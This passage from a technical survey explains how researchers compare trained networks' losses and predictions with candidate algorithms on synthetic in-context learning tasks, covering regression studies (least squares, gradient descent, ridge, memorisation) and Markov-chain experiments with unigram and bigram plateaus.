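For the coin with a uniformly drawn bias in the earlier example, the penalty on a single flip has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. If a network's true excess loss is 0.001 nats and the researcher scores the network and the optimal rule on separate samples, each needs about two million flips for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Scoring both on the same flips cancels most of the randomness, because a surprising flip gives both predictors nearly the same penalty. The difference between two similar predictors' penalties has a standard deviation of about √(2 × KL), or 0.045 nats here, so 8,000 flips are enough.

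An average over positions can also hide an error that would be obvious at one position. In the pairing task of Agarwal and colleagues, each pair uses up one of the V = 20 outputs, so the lowest possible loss on the kth pair is log₂(V − k + 1) bits. The first pair lowers this minimum by only 0.07 bits, while going from three remaining outputs to two lowers it by 0.58. The minimum averages 3.21 bits over the 19 pairs in a sequence. Suppose that a network achieves the lowest possible loss on every pair until the last, where it fails to rule out one used output and guesses among three instead of two. Its loss there is 1.58 bits instead of 1, but its average loss rises by only 0.03 bits, or 1%, which is hard to see on a training curve.

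A suboptimal candidate is another reason to compare losses position by position, because the network may do better than the candidate at some positions and worse at others. These differences can cancel in the average, as they do between chains in the table above.

The tolerance must also be much smaller than the gaps between the candidates' losses. For the same coin, the add-one estimate is optimal, but the add-half estimate, (count + ½)/(total + 1), is nearly as good. Its excess loss is 0.0035 nats after ten flips and about 0.0001 after a hundred. A network within 0.01 nats of the minimum could be following either rule. Their predictions are much easier to distinguish in well-chosen contexts. After ten heads in a row, the add-one rule gives tails a probability of 8.3%, and the add-half rule gives 4.5%.

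Changing the task can make the gaps larger. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a transformer with an exact Bayesian estimator on data from a short list of distributions. It uses lists on which the exact estimator does not do uniformly well, so both predictors have a sizeable regret (the loss above that of a rule told which distribution produced the data). Their regrets differed by much less than the size of either one. If both had been near zero, any good estimator would have seemed to match. The number of training tasks also affects the gaps in the regression and Markov chain tasks. Aswadi and colleagues note that a long list of training tasks comes to resemble the full task distribution, which makes the memorising and generalising predictors hard to separate.

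### The wind tunnel experiments

Agarwal and colleagues call their synthetic tasks "Bayesian wind tunnels". In addition to the pairing task, they used three others:

- In the hidden Markov task, a system moves unseen among five states and emits one of five symbols at each step, with probabilities that depend on the state. The program draws new probabilities for every sequence and encodes them at the start. The exact solution revises the odds of each hidden state after every symbol.
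- In the regression task, the network sees six noisy examples of a linear function of three variables and predicts the next answer as a distribution over 41 intervals.
- In the recall task, the network sees a list of cue-target pairs and must then give the target for each cue it is shown.

The transformers had 2.67 million parameters for the pairing task, 2.68 million for the hidden Markov task and 857,000 for regression. The main measure was the entropy error, the average absolute difference between the entropy of the network's predictions and that of the exact predictions. It was 0.003 bits on the pairing task and 0.000075 bits on the hidden Markov task. The regression result was noticeably worse. The reported KL divergence was 0.034 nats, and by Pinsker's inequality, a network with that divergence could misplace up to 13% of the probability on average.

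They also compared architectures. An LSTM is an older kind of recurrent network, Mamba is a newer one whose memory updates depend more flexibly on the input, and an MLP is a plain network without memory or attention.

| Architecture | Pairing, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov, entropy error (bits) | Recall, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
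| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | not given |

The MLP's failure shows that the tasks are hard enough for a match to be informative. On the pairing task, three different architectures come within about 0.01 bits of the exact entropy, so a match cannot show which internal computation a network uses. Mamba's lead on the hidden Markov task may depend largely on tuning. The transformer in the table has about 650 times the error of the one described above, although the two are almost the same size. The paper attributes this to the earlier transformer being optimised for the task, while the one in the table was matched in size for the comparison.

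Entropy is also a weaker measure than loss. If two outputs remain in the pairing task, the correct prediction gives each of them 50% and has an entropy of 1 bit. A network that gave 50% to each of two outputs that had already been used would have the same entropy, but its predictions would be completely wrong and its loss infinite. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the structure of their tasks makes such coincidences unlikely. Their plots of individual sequences are further evidence against a coincidence, since the network's entropy rises and falls with the exact entropy. Still, the excess loss would have settled the question directly, because it equals the average KL divergence.

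The KL check on the hidden Markov task gives inconsistent figures, an average KL divergence of 0.00011 nats and an average total variation distance of 0.018. By Pinsker's inequality, a divergence of 0.00011 allows a distance of at most 0.0074. Some papers define total variation without the factor of ½, which would double the limit to 0.0148, still below the reported value. Averaging over sequences doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the inequality also holds for averages. Either at least one figure is wrong or the two describe different data, and neither is reliable evidence until someone finds out which.

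The pairing task's figures for inputs that had not yet appeared, 0.00082 nats and 0.027, are compatible only if the paper left out the ½. With it, the second figure could be at most 0.020. The paper also describes the divergence as KL(model ‖ Bayes), which is infinite if the network gives any probability to an output that the exact solution rules out. Transformers practically always do, so the reported figure is presumably KL(Bayes ‖ model), which equals the excess loss. The network's predictions on this task are probably close to optimal, but the exact divergence is uncertain.

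### When the network must also infer the kind of rule

In the original tasks, the kind of rule that produced the data is known. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* removes this assumption. In its first experiment, the program chooses with equal probability between a random one-to-one pairing of 16 symbols and a rotation, which adds the same number to every input and wraps around at 16. The first pair doesn't distinguish the two. If the second pair has the same shift as the first, the odds of a rotation become 15 to 1, because a random pairing would produce that output one time in 15. After a third such pair, the odds are 210 to 1. The optimal prediction then has an entropy of 0.056 bits, while a predictor that only ruled out used outputs would have an entropy of 3.70 bits.

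A transformer with 2.8 million parameters came within 0.12 bits of the optimal entropy on average when the symbols were ordinary numbers. The error was 1.28 bits when the program relabelled the symbols at random for every sequence and gave their order at the start. According to the paper, the second network learned only to eliminate used outputs.

The paper's formulas can be used to check this explanation by treating elimination as a candidate algorithm. Averaged over all 15 predictions and both kinds of sequence, pure elimination would have an entropy error of 1.275 bits, almost exactly the measured value. The agreement is also good for two larger sets of symbols: with 32 symbols, the calculated error is 1.78 bits and the measured error is 1.84 ± 0.04, and with 64 they are 2.29 and 2.30 ± 0.02. With only 8 symbols, however, the calculated error is 0.74 and the measured error is 0.63 ± 0.01,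 so that network must have been doing something else as well. Because elimination is a suboptimal rule, one match would prove little, but three matches at values that differ by almost a factor of two are harder to attribute to chance.

Increasing the network to 316 million parameters still left an error of 1.17 bits, whereas using a fixed relabelling left an error of 0.009 bits. The difficulty was therefore doing arithmetic on symbols whose meaning kept changing.

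The network could learn rules that need no arithmetic, whether the symbols were numbers or were relabelled for every sequence. One experiment replaced rotations with involutions, which swap symbols in pairs, so that if 3 goes to 9, then 9 goes to 3. The entropy error was 0.011 bits with numbers and 0.009 bits with relabelled symbols. In another experiment, the program chose between involutions and rules that move symbols in cycles of three. The network's implied probability for each kind of rule was off by only about 0.001, but its entropy error was 0.077 bits, so it was better at recognising the kind of rule than at predicting the outputs.

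The same architecture failed to recognise polynomials modulo 17, even with ordinary numbers as symbols. For straight lines (ax + b), the simplest case, the entropy error was 1.11 bits, and a network about nine times as large did no better. The researchers did not try longer training on this task, although networks sometimes learned rotations very late. In one rotation run, the network only eliminated used outputs during a plateau of 80,000 steps, then suddenly began to recognise rotations.

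## What has the method shown about in-context regression?

Networks trained on in-context regression have matched different rules depending on their size, their architecture and the variety of tasks in their training data. The earliest experiments used networks large enough to come close to the optimal rule.

### Large transformers and least squares

Garg and colleagues trained a transformer with 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters on noise-free linear functions of 20 variables. Training took 500,000 steps with 64 new functions per step, or 32 million functions. The transformer's normalised error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares is optimal here and has zero error from 20 examples on, so all of the transformer's error is excess loss. The transformer's predictions therefore typically differed from those of least squares by about 14% of the answers' standard deviation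 after 20 examples (the square root of 0.02), and by 2.4% after 40.

The comparison included two cruder rules. One was nearest neighbours, which averages the answers to the most similar inputs. The other estimates w by averaging the products yᵢxᵢ, which is equivalent to one gradient step with a step size of 1. Its expected error is (d + 1)/n, which is 1.05 after 20 examples, slightly worse than always predicting zero, and 0.525 after 40. With the best step size, the error after 40 examples would have been 0.344, still more than 500 times the network's error, so the weakness of this baseline doesn't affect the conclusion.

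A network could also achieve a low error by storing the training functions and picking whichever fits the examples best. Garg and colleagues ruled this out by estimating that even the best of the 32 million training functions would have an average error of about 0.2. They also trained a network on only 10,000 functions. The best of these would have an error of about 0.5, but the network did about as well as the one trained on 32 million.

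Every method that solves the equations exactly has an error near zero after 40 examples, so such an error does not identify the algorithm. With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many vectors fit, and methods differ in which one they pick. Garg and colleagues measured how the network's prediction changed as they varied the new input, which reveals the direction of the vector that the network is in effect using. At every number of examples, this vector pointed almost exactly along the projection of w onto the span of the example inputs, which is the direction that minimum-norm least squares picks.

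### Smaller networks and other rules

Akyürek and colleagues compared transformers' predictions with those of a longer list of candidates: nearest neighbours, one gradient step, a pass of gradient descent that takes the examples one at a time, ridge regression with various penalties, and least squares. On noise-free data from functions of 8 variables, the normalised mean squared difference between the predictions of a 16-layer transformer and those of least squares was below 0.01 at almost any number of examples. The other candidates matched the transformer less closely.

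They then added noise with variance σ² and drew the functions' weights with variance τ², which makes σ²/τ² the best penalty for ridge regression. For every combination of variances they tried, this was also the penalty that best reproduced the network's predictions. This is stronger evidence than a match on a single task, because the predictions changed to match when the researchers changed the optimal rule.

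The closest candidate also depended on the size of the network. On noise-free data with too few examples to determine the answer, networks with one layer were closest to a single gradient step, those with two to four layers to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Varying the width produced a similar sequence. Ridge regression is not optimal without noise, so the networks with two to four layers were close to a worse rule than the deeper networks were. However, the closest candidate is only the closest of those compared, and the one-layer networks were not really close to any of them. Ridge regression also has an adjustable penalty, which gives it more chances to fit.

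Akyürek and colleagues looked for evidence about the mechanism by training probes, small auxiliary networks that predict a given quantity from another network's activations. They probed for Xᵀy, which gradient descent and ridge regression both compute, and for the least-squares estimate of w. On a task with 4 variables, probes recovered Xᵀy from about layer 7 and the estimate from about layer 12. The probes did significantly worse on a control network trained on a single fixed vector, a task that doesn't require in-context learning.

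The order fits a program that computes Xᵀy and then solves for w, but many regression methods use that order. Two-layer probes also did better than linear ones, so the network does not store these quantities in the simple form that Akyürek and colleagues used in their hand-designed regression transformers.

### One attention layer and one gradient step

The one-layer case became much clearer in a simpler architecture. A layer of linear attention takes the dot product of the new input x with each earlier input, multiplies it by a value derived from that example, and adds up the results. If the value is the example's answer times η/n, the output is

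(η/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

This is exactly the prediction after one gradient step of size η from zero, so there are weights that make the layer perform a gradient step. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) tested whether training produces such weights.

Their task had 10 variables, 10 noise-free examples and inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The candidate was one gradient step with its step size tuned on 10,000 tasks. Repeating the earlier calculation with uniform instead of normally distributed inputs gives a normalised error of 0.495 for the best single step, while least squares would have an error of zero. Because the candidate is so far from optimal, a model could match its loss and still make very different predictions.

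Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained network had the same loss as gradient descent, nearly the same predictions, and nearly the same sensitivity to changes in the new input. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched weights designed by hand to perform gradient descent, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss. The trained layer also behaved like gradient descent when the researchers applied it repeatedly, and it failed in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. For this small network, the loss, predictions and weights all support the conclusion that it performs gradient descent.

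Networks with more than one layer did not match plain gradient descent. A network with K layers generally had a lower loss than K steps of the algorithm, so the researchers devised a new candidate, GD++, which also multiplies the inputs by I − γXᵀX at each step (X is again the matrix whose rows are the inputs). This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so the steps make more even progress in all directions. With tuned values of η and γ, GD++ matched a network that applied one layer twice, including on inputs outside the training range. For a network with five different layers, GD++ needed separate values of η and γ for each layer, which added ten parameters. Averaging that network's trained weights with the hand-designed ones raised the loss, so the evidence about its mechanism is weaker. The match in loss is also less convincing than for one layer, because the researchers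 devised GD++ after the original candidate had failed and tuned it to fit.

In another experiment, the loss helped show what each layer of a network did. The earlier networks received each input joined to its answer, but ordinary transformers receive them one after the other. In that format, a two-layer network reached the loss of one gradient step, not two. Just before its loss dropped to that value, the first layer's output became highly sensitive to the neighbouring item in the sequence. The first layer was probably joining each input to its answer, which left only the second layer to take a gradient step.

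### Why the layer learns this rule

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) proved in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* that, for standard normal inputs, any weights that minimize a linear attention layer's expected loss make it take one gradient step.

Their proof starts from the vector that the layer is in effect using to make its prediction. It rewrites the loss as a constant plus the mean squared distance between this vector and the ridge regression estimate, which is the optimal one. The layer cannot produce the ridge estimate, because that requires inverting a matrix that depends on the inputs, and one layer of linear attention can only multiply and add. Among the vectors that it can produce, a multiple of Xᵀy comes closest on average. The best multiple is

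E[ŵ · Xᵀy] / E[‖Xᵀy‖²]

where ŵ is the ridge estimate and E denotes the average over tasks and data. This works out to 1/(n + d + 1 + σ²), which is the best step size from the earlier formulas divided by n.

Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear functions with nonlinear ones, such as neural networks with random weights. The layer with the lowest loss still takes one gradient step on a linear regression problem, because it cannot use the nonlinear structure. A match with one gradient step is therefore at least as much evidence about the architecture's limits as about the task.

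A plain gradient step is no longer optimal when the inputs are correlated or have unequal variances. If their covariance matrix is Λ, the average of the products yᵢxᵢ tends to Λw instead of w, so a good rule has to undo the effect of Λ. Zhang and colleagues proved that training on noise-free prompts with N examples leads to the estimate

ŵ = Γ⁻¹ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, where Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ / N) I

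and tr Λ is the sum of the variances. This is a preconditioned gradient step, meaning that a matrix takes the place of the single step size. When Λ is the identity, it reduces to the plain step with the best step size for N examples.

Suppose ten of 20 variables have variance 1.8 and the other ten have 0.2. With prompts of 40 examples, the preconditioned step has a normalised error of 0.281 and the best plain step has 0.295. With 400 examples, the errors are 0.047 and 0.106, so the plain step's error is more than twice as large. A researcher who compared losses only on short prompts could easily mistake one rule for the other.

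Some proofs also cover deeper networks. According to Mahankali and colleagues, a concurrent paper by Ahn and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with restricted weights achieves its lowest loss by taking two steps of preconditioned gradient descent. For deeper networks with fewer restrictions, a generalised form of GD++ corresponds to a critical point, where the gradient of the loss is zero. Training could therefore end there, though another solution may have a lower loss.

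### Memorising or generalising

In most of these experiments, the network saw new functions throughout training. Raventós and colleagues instead drew every training sequence from a fixed list of M regression vectors. They called M the task diversity and varied it up to 2²⁰ (about a million). They trained their main network, an eight-layer transformer, on functions of 8 variables for 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each.

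The two reference rules were the memorising predictor for the list and ridge regression. With up to about 64 vectors in the list, the network's loss was close to the memorising predictor's on training tasks and much higher than ridge regression's on new tasks. With more vectors, its loss moved towards ridge regression's on both kinds of task. The memorising predictor also approaches ridge regression as the list grows, but the network did so with far fewer vectors and ended with a much lower loss than the memorising predictor on new tasks.

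The losses change smoothly with M, but Raventós and colleagues found a threshold by giving the network more training data from the same list. The memorising predictor is optimal for a list of any length, yet more data brought the network's predictions closer to it only for lists of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) vectors. From 2¹⁵ (32,768) vectors, more data brought them closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same whether they doubled the number of training steps or the number of sequences per step. They extrapolate from finite training runs that the change would become perfectly sharp with unlimited data.

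Above the threshold, the network is close to optimal on new tasks but not on the tasks it trains on. If a network makes the same predictions as ridge regression, its excess loss on the training tasks is exactly the mean squared difference between those predictions and the memorising predictor's. This follows from the excess-loss identity for squared error.

A rough calculation shows where this extra loss arises. Picking out one vector from 16,384 takes 14 bits of information, and with a noise variance of 0.25, about eight examples supply that much on average. Soon afterwards, the memorising predictor can usually identify the vector, and nearly all of its remaining loss is noise. Ridge regression still has a normalised error, excluding noise, of about 0.16 after eight examples and 0.03 after fifteen, according to the large-dimension formula. The network did not use the list, although doing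 so could have lowered its training loss.

To test whether the network had memorised the list of vectors imprecisely, Raventós and colleagues built a blurred memorising predictor, which treats the current vector as only close to one on the list. They chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, but the network still did better than this predictor.

The threshold depends on the network as well as the task. A four-layer network with half the width had a threshold between 2¹¹ and 2¹² vectors, and increasing its width or depth raised the threshold. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold for the main network but also reduced its accuracy somewhat. The threshold also rose with the number of variables, from roughly 2¹⁴ for 8 variables to 2¹⁶ for 32. This increase is slow compared with that in the number of vectors needed to cover all directions evenly, which grows exponentially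 with the number of variables.

### Networks that generalise first and memorise later

A network that ends training close to the memorising predictor may have been close to ridge regression earlier. In the smaller networks of Raventós and colleagues, the difference from ridge regression on new tasks first shrank and then grew when M was below the threshold. For most of these lists, the training time at which the difference began to grow was proportional to M^0.47, so a list four times as long roughly doubled that time.

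Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied this reversal in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on functions of 8 variables, with a noise variance of 0.125. The fully trained networks were close to the memorising predictor when the list had up to 128 vectors, and close to ridge regression when it had 362 or more. With 182 or 256 vectors, they were in between. For lists of 16 to 128 vectors, the loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression during training, then rose to that of the memorising predictor.

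This rise could have occurred only on unfamiliar tasks, so Carroll and colleagues also examined predictions on a training task. Each list had the same first vector, so they could give every network the same 512 sequences generated from it. They recorded the predictions at many points in training and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the predictions varied most. The second direction was correlated with the difference between ridge regression and the memorising predictor, although the analysis used neither rule. Along this direction, the networks with intermediate lists moved first towards ridge regression and then towards the memorising predictor. The first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so a plot of them leaves out much of what changed.

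Their explanation is a trade-off between loss and complexity, which they borrow from a theory of Bayesian inference. According to the theory, with n data points, the posterior favours the solution with the lower value of

n · loss + λ · ln n

plus smaller terms. Here λ is the local learning coefficient, which can be thought of as the number of parameters that the solution effectively uses. Because n grows faster than ln n, a simple solution can win at first and a more accurate but more complex one later. The switch comes when n/ln n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. For example, if the complex solution has a λ that is higher by 50 and a loss that is lower by 0.01, the ratio is 5,000 and the switch comes at about 55,000 data points. With half the difference in loss, it comes at about 117,000.

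In the regression task, ridge regression would be the simple solution and the memorising predictor the complex one. A longer list brings their losses closer together and should be harder to store, so the network should switch to memorising later. For a very short list, memorising is both simpler and more accurate, so the network should go straight to it.

Carroll and colleagues tested this by estimating λ for their fully trained networks from how much the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The estimate for memorising networks increased with M and passed the value for ridge regression at about the list length where the reversal began, as the explanation requires. Above 32 vectors, the estimate unexpectedly stopped rising, and they suggest that those networks may have only partly approximated the memorising predictor.

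A more serious difficulty is that the theory predicts every network will eventually switch, but the networks with 362 or more vectors never did. Carroll and colleagues do not settle why, but they name limited capacity and insufficient training as possible reasons. Ordinary training is also not Bayesian inference, and it may follow a somewhat different principle.

### Softmax attention with several heads

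The optimality proofs concern linear attention, but standard transformers use softmax attention, which turns the dot products into positive weights that add up to 1, and usually have several attention heads in parallel. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) trained single layers of this kind on functions of 5 variables, with 40 examples and a noise variance of 0.1 (a tenth of the signal variance).

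A layer with one head learned to predict a scaled average of the earlier answers, giving more weight to those whose inputs were similar to the new input. Layers with two or more heads all had the same, lower loss, which matched the loss of one step of gradient descent.

The weights revealed a slightly different rule. In the two-head layer, one head gave more weight to examples whose inputs pointed in the same direction as the new input, and the other gave more weight to those pointing the opposite way. Write γ for the strength of this preference, x̄ for the average input and ȳ for the average answer. When γ is small, the weighted averages that the two heads compute are approximately

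ȳ ± γ · (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) · x

The layer subtracts one from the other, so ȳ cancels, leaving a gradient step on inputs with their average removed. He et al. call this debiased gradient descent. In a four-head layer, one head gave more weight to similar inputs, two gave more weight to opposite ones and one did nothing, but the result was the same.

The theory gives a step size of 1/(1 + (1 + σ²)d/n), or 0.88 with these settings. The trained weights were about 0.13 for γ and 3.5 for the factor that multiplies each head's output, which implies a step size of 2 × 0.13 × 3.5 = 0.91. The difference is within the rounding error of the published weights.

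The correction would have been hard to detect from the loss. A gradient step loses exactly one example's worth of information when the average input is removed, so the best debiased step with 40 examples has the same error as the best plain step with 39. Excluding noise, that error is 0.143, compared with 0.140 for the best plain step with 40 examples. The two steps are easier to tell apart by their predictions, because adding the same number to every answer in the prompt generally shifts the plain step's prediction but leaves the debiased one unchanged.

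He and colleagues also describe the learned rule as optimal up to a constant factor, but on this task that factor is about ten. Ridge regression has an error of about 0.014, excluding noise, which is a tenth of the error of either gradient step. With correlated inputs, their networks learned a preconditioned version of the debiased step, so the candidate needs both preconditioning and debiasing.

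## What has it shown about Markov chains and other discrete sequences?

On Markov chains, a single network often matches several candidate algorithms in turn as it trains, and its loss curve can plateau near the calculated loss of each one. In the regression experiments, by contrast, researchers mostly compared candidates with fully trained networks.

### The unigram plateau

Edelman and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers on Markov chains with two or three symbols, drawing a new chain for every sequence. The loss fell quickly, improved only slightly for a long time, then fell quickly again to near the lowest possible value. During the plateau, the loss matched the calculated loss of the unigram rule, and it ended near that of the bigram rule. In a transformer with one layer, the loss never fell a second time.

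Many predictors have the same loss as the unigram rule, so the researchers also measured the KL divergence between the network's predictions and each candidate rule's. Early in training, the divergences from the unigram and bigram rules both fell, but the one from the unigram rule fell much further. Around the second drop in loss, the network's predictions moved away from the unigram rule's and towards the bigram rule's.

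The KL divergence of the network's predictions from the unigram rule is more informative than their divergence from the bigram rule. In a long context the bigram rule is practically optimal, so the divergence from it is just the excess loss, which the training curve already shows. The divergence from the unigram rule is zero only if the network makes the same predictions as that rule.

The attention patterns supported the same interpretation of the final stage. Both layers began by attending evenly and ended up forming the induction head described earlier. The patterns are weaker evidence about the plateau because, as the paper points out, the second layer's attention depends on the first layer's output. Its pattern could therefore look quite different from the final one even when its own weights are close to their final values.

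A network can also skip a simple rule it can express. Edelman and colleagues trained a simplified model, with one matrix and one list of position weights, that can express both the unigram and bigram rules. It learned the bigram rule, and its loss stayed at the unigram level for little or no time beforehand.

In a harder version of the task, each symbol depends on the two before it, so the best rule is the trigram rule. A transformer with three attention heads per layer went through four stages, in which its predictions were closest to the uniform guess, then the unigram rule, then the bigram rule and finally the trigram rule. Networks with one head per layer never did better than the bigram rule. A researcher who sees the loss flatten at the bigram level therefore cannot tell from the curve up to that point whether the network will improve further.

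### Four rules for a fixed list of chains

When every sequence comes from a new chain, a model has no fixed set of chains to memorise. *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) instead used training sequences generated from a fixed list of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten symbols. Raventós and colleagues had used a fixed list of regression vectors in the same way.

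The four candidate algorithms differ in whether they count symbols or transitions, and in whether they use the counts to recognise a chain on the list or to estimate the current chain from scratch. The two that estimate are the unigram rule, which counts symbols, and the bigram rule, which counts transitions. The bigram rule, with its add-one estimate, is the generalising predictor for this task.

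The two recognising rules give each chain n on the list a weight that depends on the symbols x₁ to x_t seen so far:

- counting symbols: wₙ ∝ pₙ · πₙ(x₁) · πₙ(x₂) · … · πₙ(x_t)
- counting transitions: wₙ ∝ pₙ · Tₙ(x₁ → x₂) · … · Tₙ(x_{t−1} → x_t)

Here pₙ is the probability that the program picks chain n, πₙ is the chain's stationary distribution and Tₙ contains its transition probabilities. Both rules then predict the next symbol with the weighted average of Tₙ(x_t → next) over the chains. The rule that counts transitions is the memorising predictor. The rule that counts symbols, which we can call unigram recognition, ignores their order when identifying the chain but still uses the last symbol to predict the next one.

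Suppose the list has two equally likely chains with symbols A and B. In the first, A switches to B with probability 0.1 and B switches to A with probability 0.3. In the second, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.9. Both chains spend three quarters of their time in A. After the sequence AAAAAABB, the four rules give these probabilities that the next symbol is A:

| Rule | Reasoning | Probability of A |
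|---|---|---|
| Unigram rule | Six of the eight symbols were A | 0.70 |
| Unigram recognition | Symbol counts cannot separate the chains, so it averages 0.3 and 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Memorising predictor | The transitions favour the first chain by 8.2 to 1 | 0.37 |
| Bigram rule | The only earlier B was followed by B | 0.33 |

On chains that are not on the list, the recognising rules can do worse than guessing uniformly. With ten symbols and uniformly drawn rows, predicting with a randomly chosen wrong chain has an average excess loss of 0.90 nats, while a uniform guess has 0.37. Park and colleagues show that even the closest chain on the list is usually a worse substitute for a new chain than the average of all the chains. As the context grows, the memorising predictor settles on one chain, so its predictions for new chains get worse.

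### The shuffling test

Park and colleagues tested for these strategies with two measurements that do not involve comparing losses. To find out whether a network used transitions, they shuffled the symbols in the context and measured how much less accurate its predictions became. Shuffling keeps the symbol counts but destroys the order of the symbols, so it should affect only a network that uses transitions. They divided the increase in error by the error of a perfect unigram prediction.

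The other measurement tested whether the network used its list of training chains. They gave the network sequences from a new chain and worked out the transition probabilities its predictions implied. They then compared these probabilities with the nearest chain on the training list and the nearest chain on a freshly drawn list of the same length. If the network doesn't use its training list, the probabilities should be about equally close to both.

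The two scores together divided the combinations of training time and list length into four regions. In each region, the network's predictions had a low KL divergence from those of the corresponding rule. With enough training, networks with short lists ended up predicting like the memorising predictor, and those with long lists like the bigram rule. At intermediate lengths, the network first relied on the list, then switched to the bigram rule, and slowly returned to the list. With 128 chains, for example, the error on both listed and new chains dropped sharply after about 600 steps, but the error on new chains later rose again.

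The shuffling test has the advantage of not requiring a candidate's exact formula. A researcher who assumes the wrong prior will calculate the wrong loss for the bigram rule, but shuffling will still disrupt a network that uses transitions.

The boundaries between the regions depend on the network and the data. When the researchers made the network four times as wide and kept the total computation fixed, the bigram rule appeared only once the list was 16 times as long. With two symbols instead of ten, each chain has far fewer probabilities to store, and the network relied on its list even at 2,048 chains.

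### Mixtures of rules

Near the boundaries, no single rule described the networks well. Park and colleagues therefore fitted a weighted average of the four rules' predictions to the network's predictions at each point in training. The weights could not be negative and had to add up to 1.

The squared error of the fit was around 0.001 in most conditions and about 0.005 at the boundaries. The paper compares these values with 1, the sum of the probabilities in a prediction. A stricter comparison is with 0.08, the average squared distance between a random row of ten transition probabilities and a uniform guess. If the paper's error is also a sum over the ten symbols, the mixture's error is about 1% of 0.08 in most conditions and 6% at the boundaries.

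The weights are fitted separately at each point, and that flexibility could partly explain a good fit. To check this, the researchers replaced the four rules with four arbitrary predictors, such as one that always used the same random transition matrix. The fitted weights then stayed largely constant during training and showed no phases. When the researchers fitted all eight predictors together, the arbitrary ones received almost no weight.

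A stricter test fitted the mixture's weights only on listed chains, then used them to predict the network's error on new chains. The mixture correctly predicted when this error would fall and rise again. Its predicted error was always slightly too high, so the mixture leaves out something the network does on new chains.

The mixture can also show changes that are not visible in the loss. In one run with 128 chains and a different way of encoding positions, the error on listed chains fell smoothly while the fitted weights shifted from rule to rule. When the bigram rule appeared, the error on listed chains hardly changed, but the error on new chains changed drastically. Park and colleagues treat the error on listed chains as essentially the training loss. The two differ slightly because the divergence was measured in the opposite direction and only after 400 symbols, but the paper's plots of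 the loss itself look similar. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence that a network has kept to one strategy.

### Plateaus that depend on the length of the list

Gibson and colleagues studied the same kind of task with ten symbols, sequences of up to 256 symbols and lists of 8 to 1,024 chains. They drew the calculated losses of the four rules across the training curves, which had different plateaus for different lists:

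- With a short list, the loss flattened briefly near the line for unigram recognition and then fell to that of the memorising predictor.
- With a list of intermediate length, it dropped steeply to the bigram rule's line and later continued below it towards the memorising predictor's.
- With a long list, it dropped abruptly to the bigram rule's line and stayed near it.

The bigram rule is the best predictor for someone who knows only how the program draws chains. In the intermediate case, a training loss clearly below the bigram rule's loss is therefore enough to show that the network has stored something about the particular chains on its list.

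The calculated losses depend on the number of chains in the list and the length of the sequences, so the researchers recalculated them for each setting. Unigram recognition gets worse as the list grows, because more chains have similar symbol frequencies, and once the list is long enough its loss exceeds the bigram rule's. With 128 chains, the memorising predictor is close to its final loss after about 100 symbols, and unigram recognition is close to its own after about 1,000. The bigram rule's loss becomes comparable to the memorising predictor's only after about 10,000 symbols.

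The earlier calculation for two symbols explains why the bigram rule improves slowly. With ten symbols, the rule has to estimate ten rows of nine free probabilities each. Each free probability adds about 1/(2n) nats to the excess loss after n symbols, so the total is about 45/n nats, or 0.045 after 1,000 symbols and 0.0045 after 10,000. On sequences of 256 symbols, the memorising predictor therefore has a considerable advantage over the bigram rule, and a network can gain this advantage by storing its chains.

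Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. When the training list had fewer than about 94 chains, the network went from the unigram rule to unigram recognition and never formed an induction head. With more than 94, it formed one and adopted the bigram rule, after a training time that hardly depended on the length of the list. The change was sharp. When they trained 64 networks on the same list of 94 chains, some adopted the bigram rule fairly early, and the rest still hadn't adopted it after 50,000 steps.

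Above the second threshold, near 7,000 chains, the network should keep the bigram rule however long it trains. No experiment can observe this directly, so the researchers extrapolated. They measured how long after the network adopted the bigram rule its training loss fell below the loss calculated for that rule. With K chains, this time grew roughly in proportion to 1/(7,000 − K)², which becomes infinite at 7,000. They also measured the fraction of chains that networks had memorised and extended the trend to zero, which gave a threshold of about 5,000. The second threshold is therefore much less certain than the first.

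### When two candidates are both close to a uniform guess

In one of Gibson and colleagues' comparisons, the network's early predictions with long lists were close to those of both the unigram rule and unigram recognition, so the result seems to support both. The researchers caution that this happens because both rules are close to a uniform guess over the ten symbols.

The size of this effect is easy to estimate. The more symbols a random chain has, the more nearly equal its long-run symbol frequencies are. Treating the frequencies as small deviations from 1/k gives the following approximate long-context losses for ten symbols, alongside the values calculated earlier for two:

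| Rule | Loss with 2 symbols (nats) | Loss with 10 symbols (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.693 | 2.30 |
| Unigram rule | 0.564 | 2.26 |
| Bigram rule | 0.481 | 1.93 |

The unigram rule accounts for more than half of the improvement in loss from a uniform guess to the bigram rule when there are two symbols, but only about an eighth when there are ten. In the ten-symbol case, a plateau at the unigram loss is therefore hard to distinguish from one at the uniform loss on a plot that runs from 2.30 down to 1.93. A small divergence between the model's predictions and the unigram rule is also weak evidence that the model follows that rule, unless its divergence from a uniform guess is clearly larger.

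### Predicting the mixture in advance

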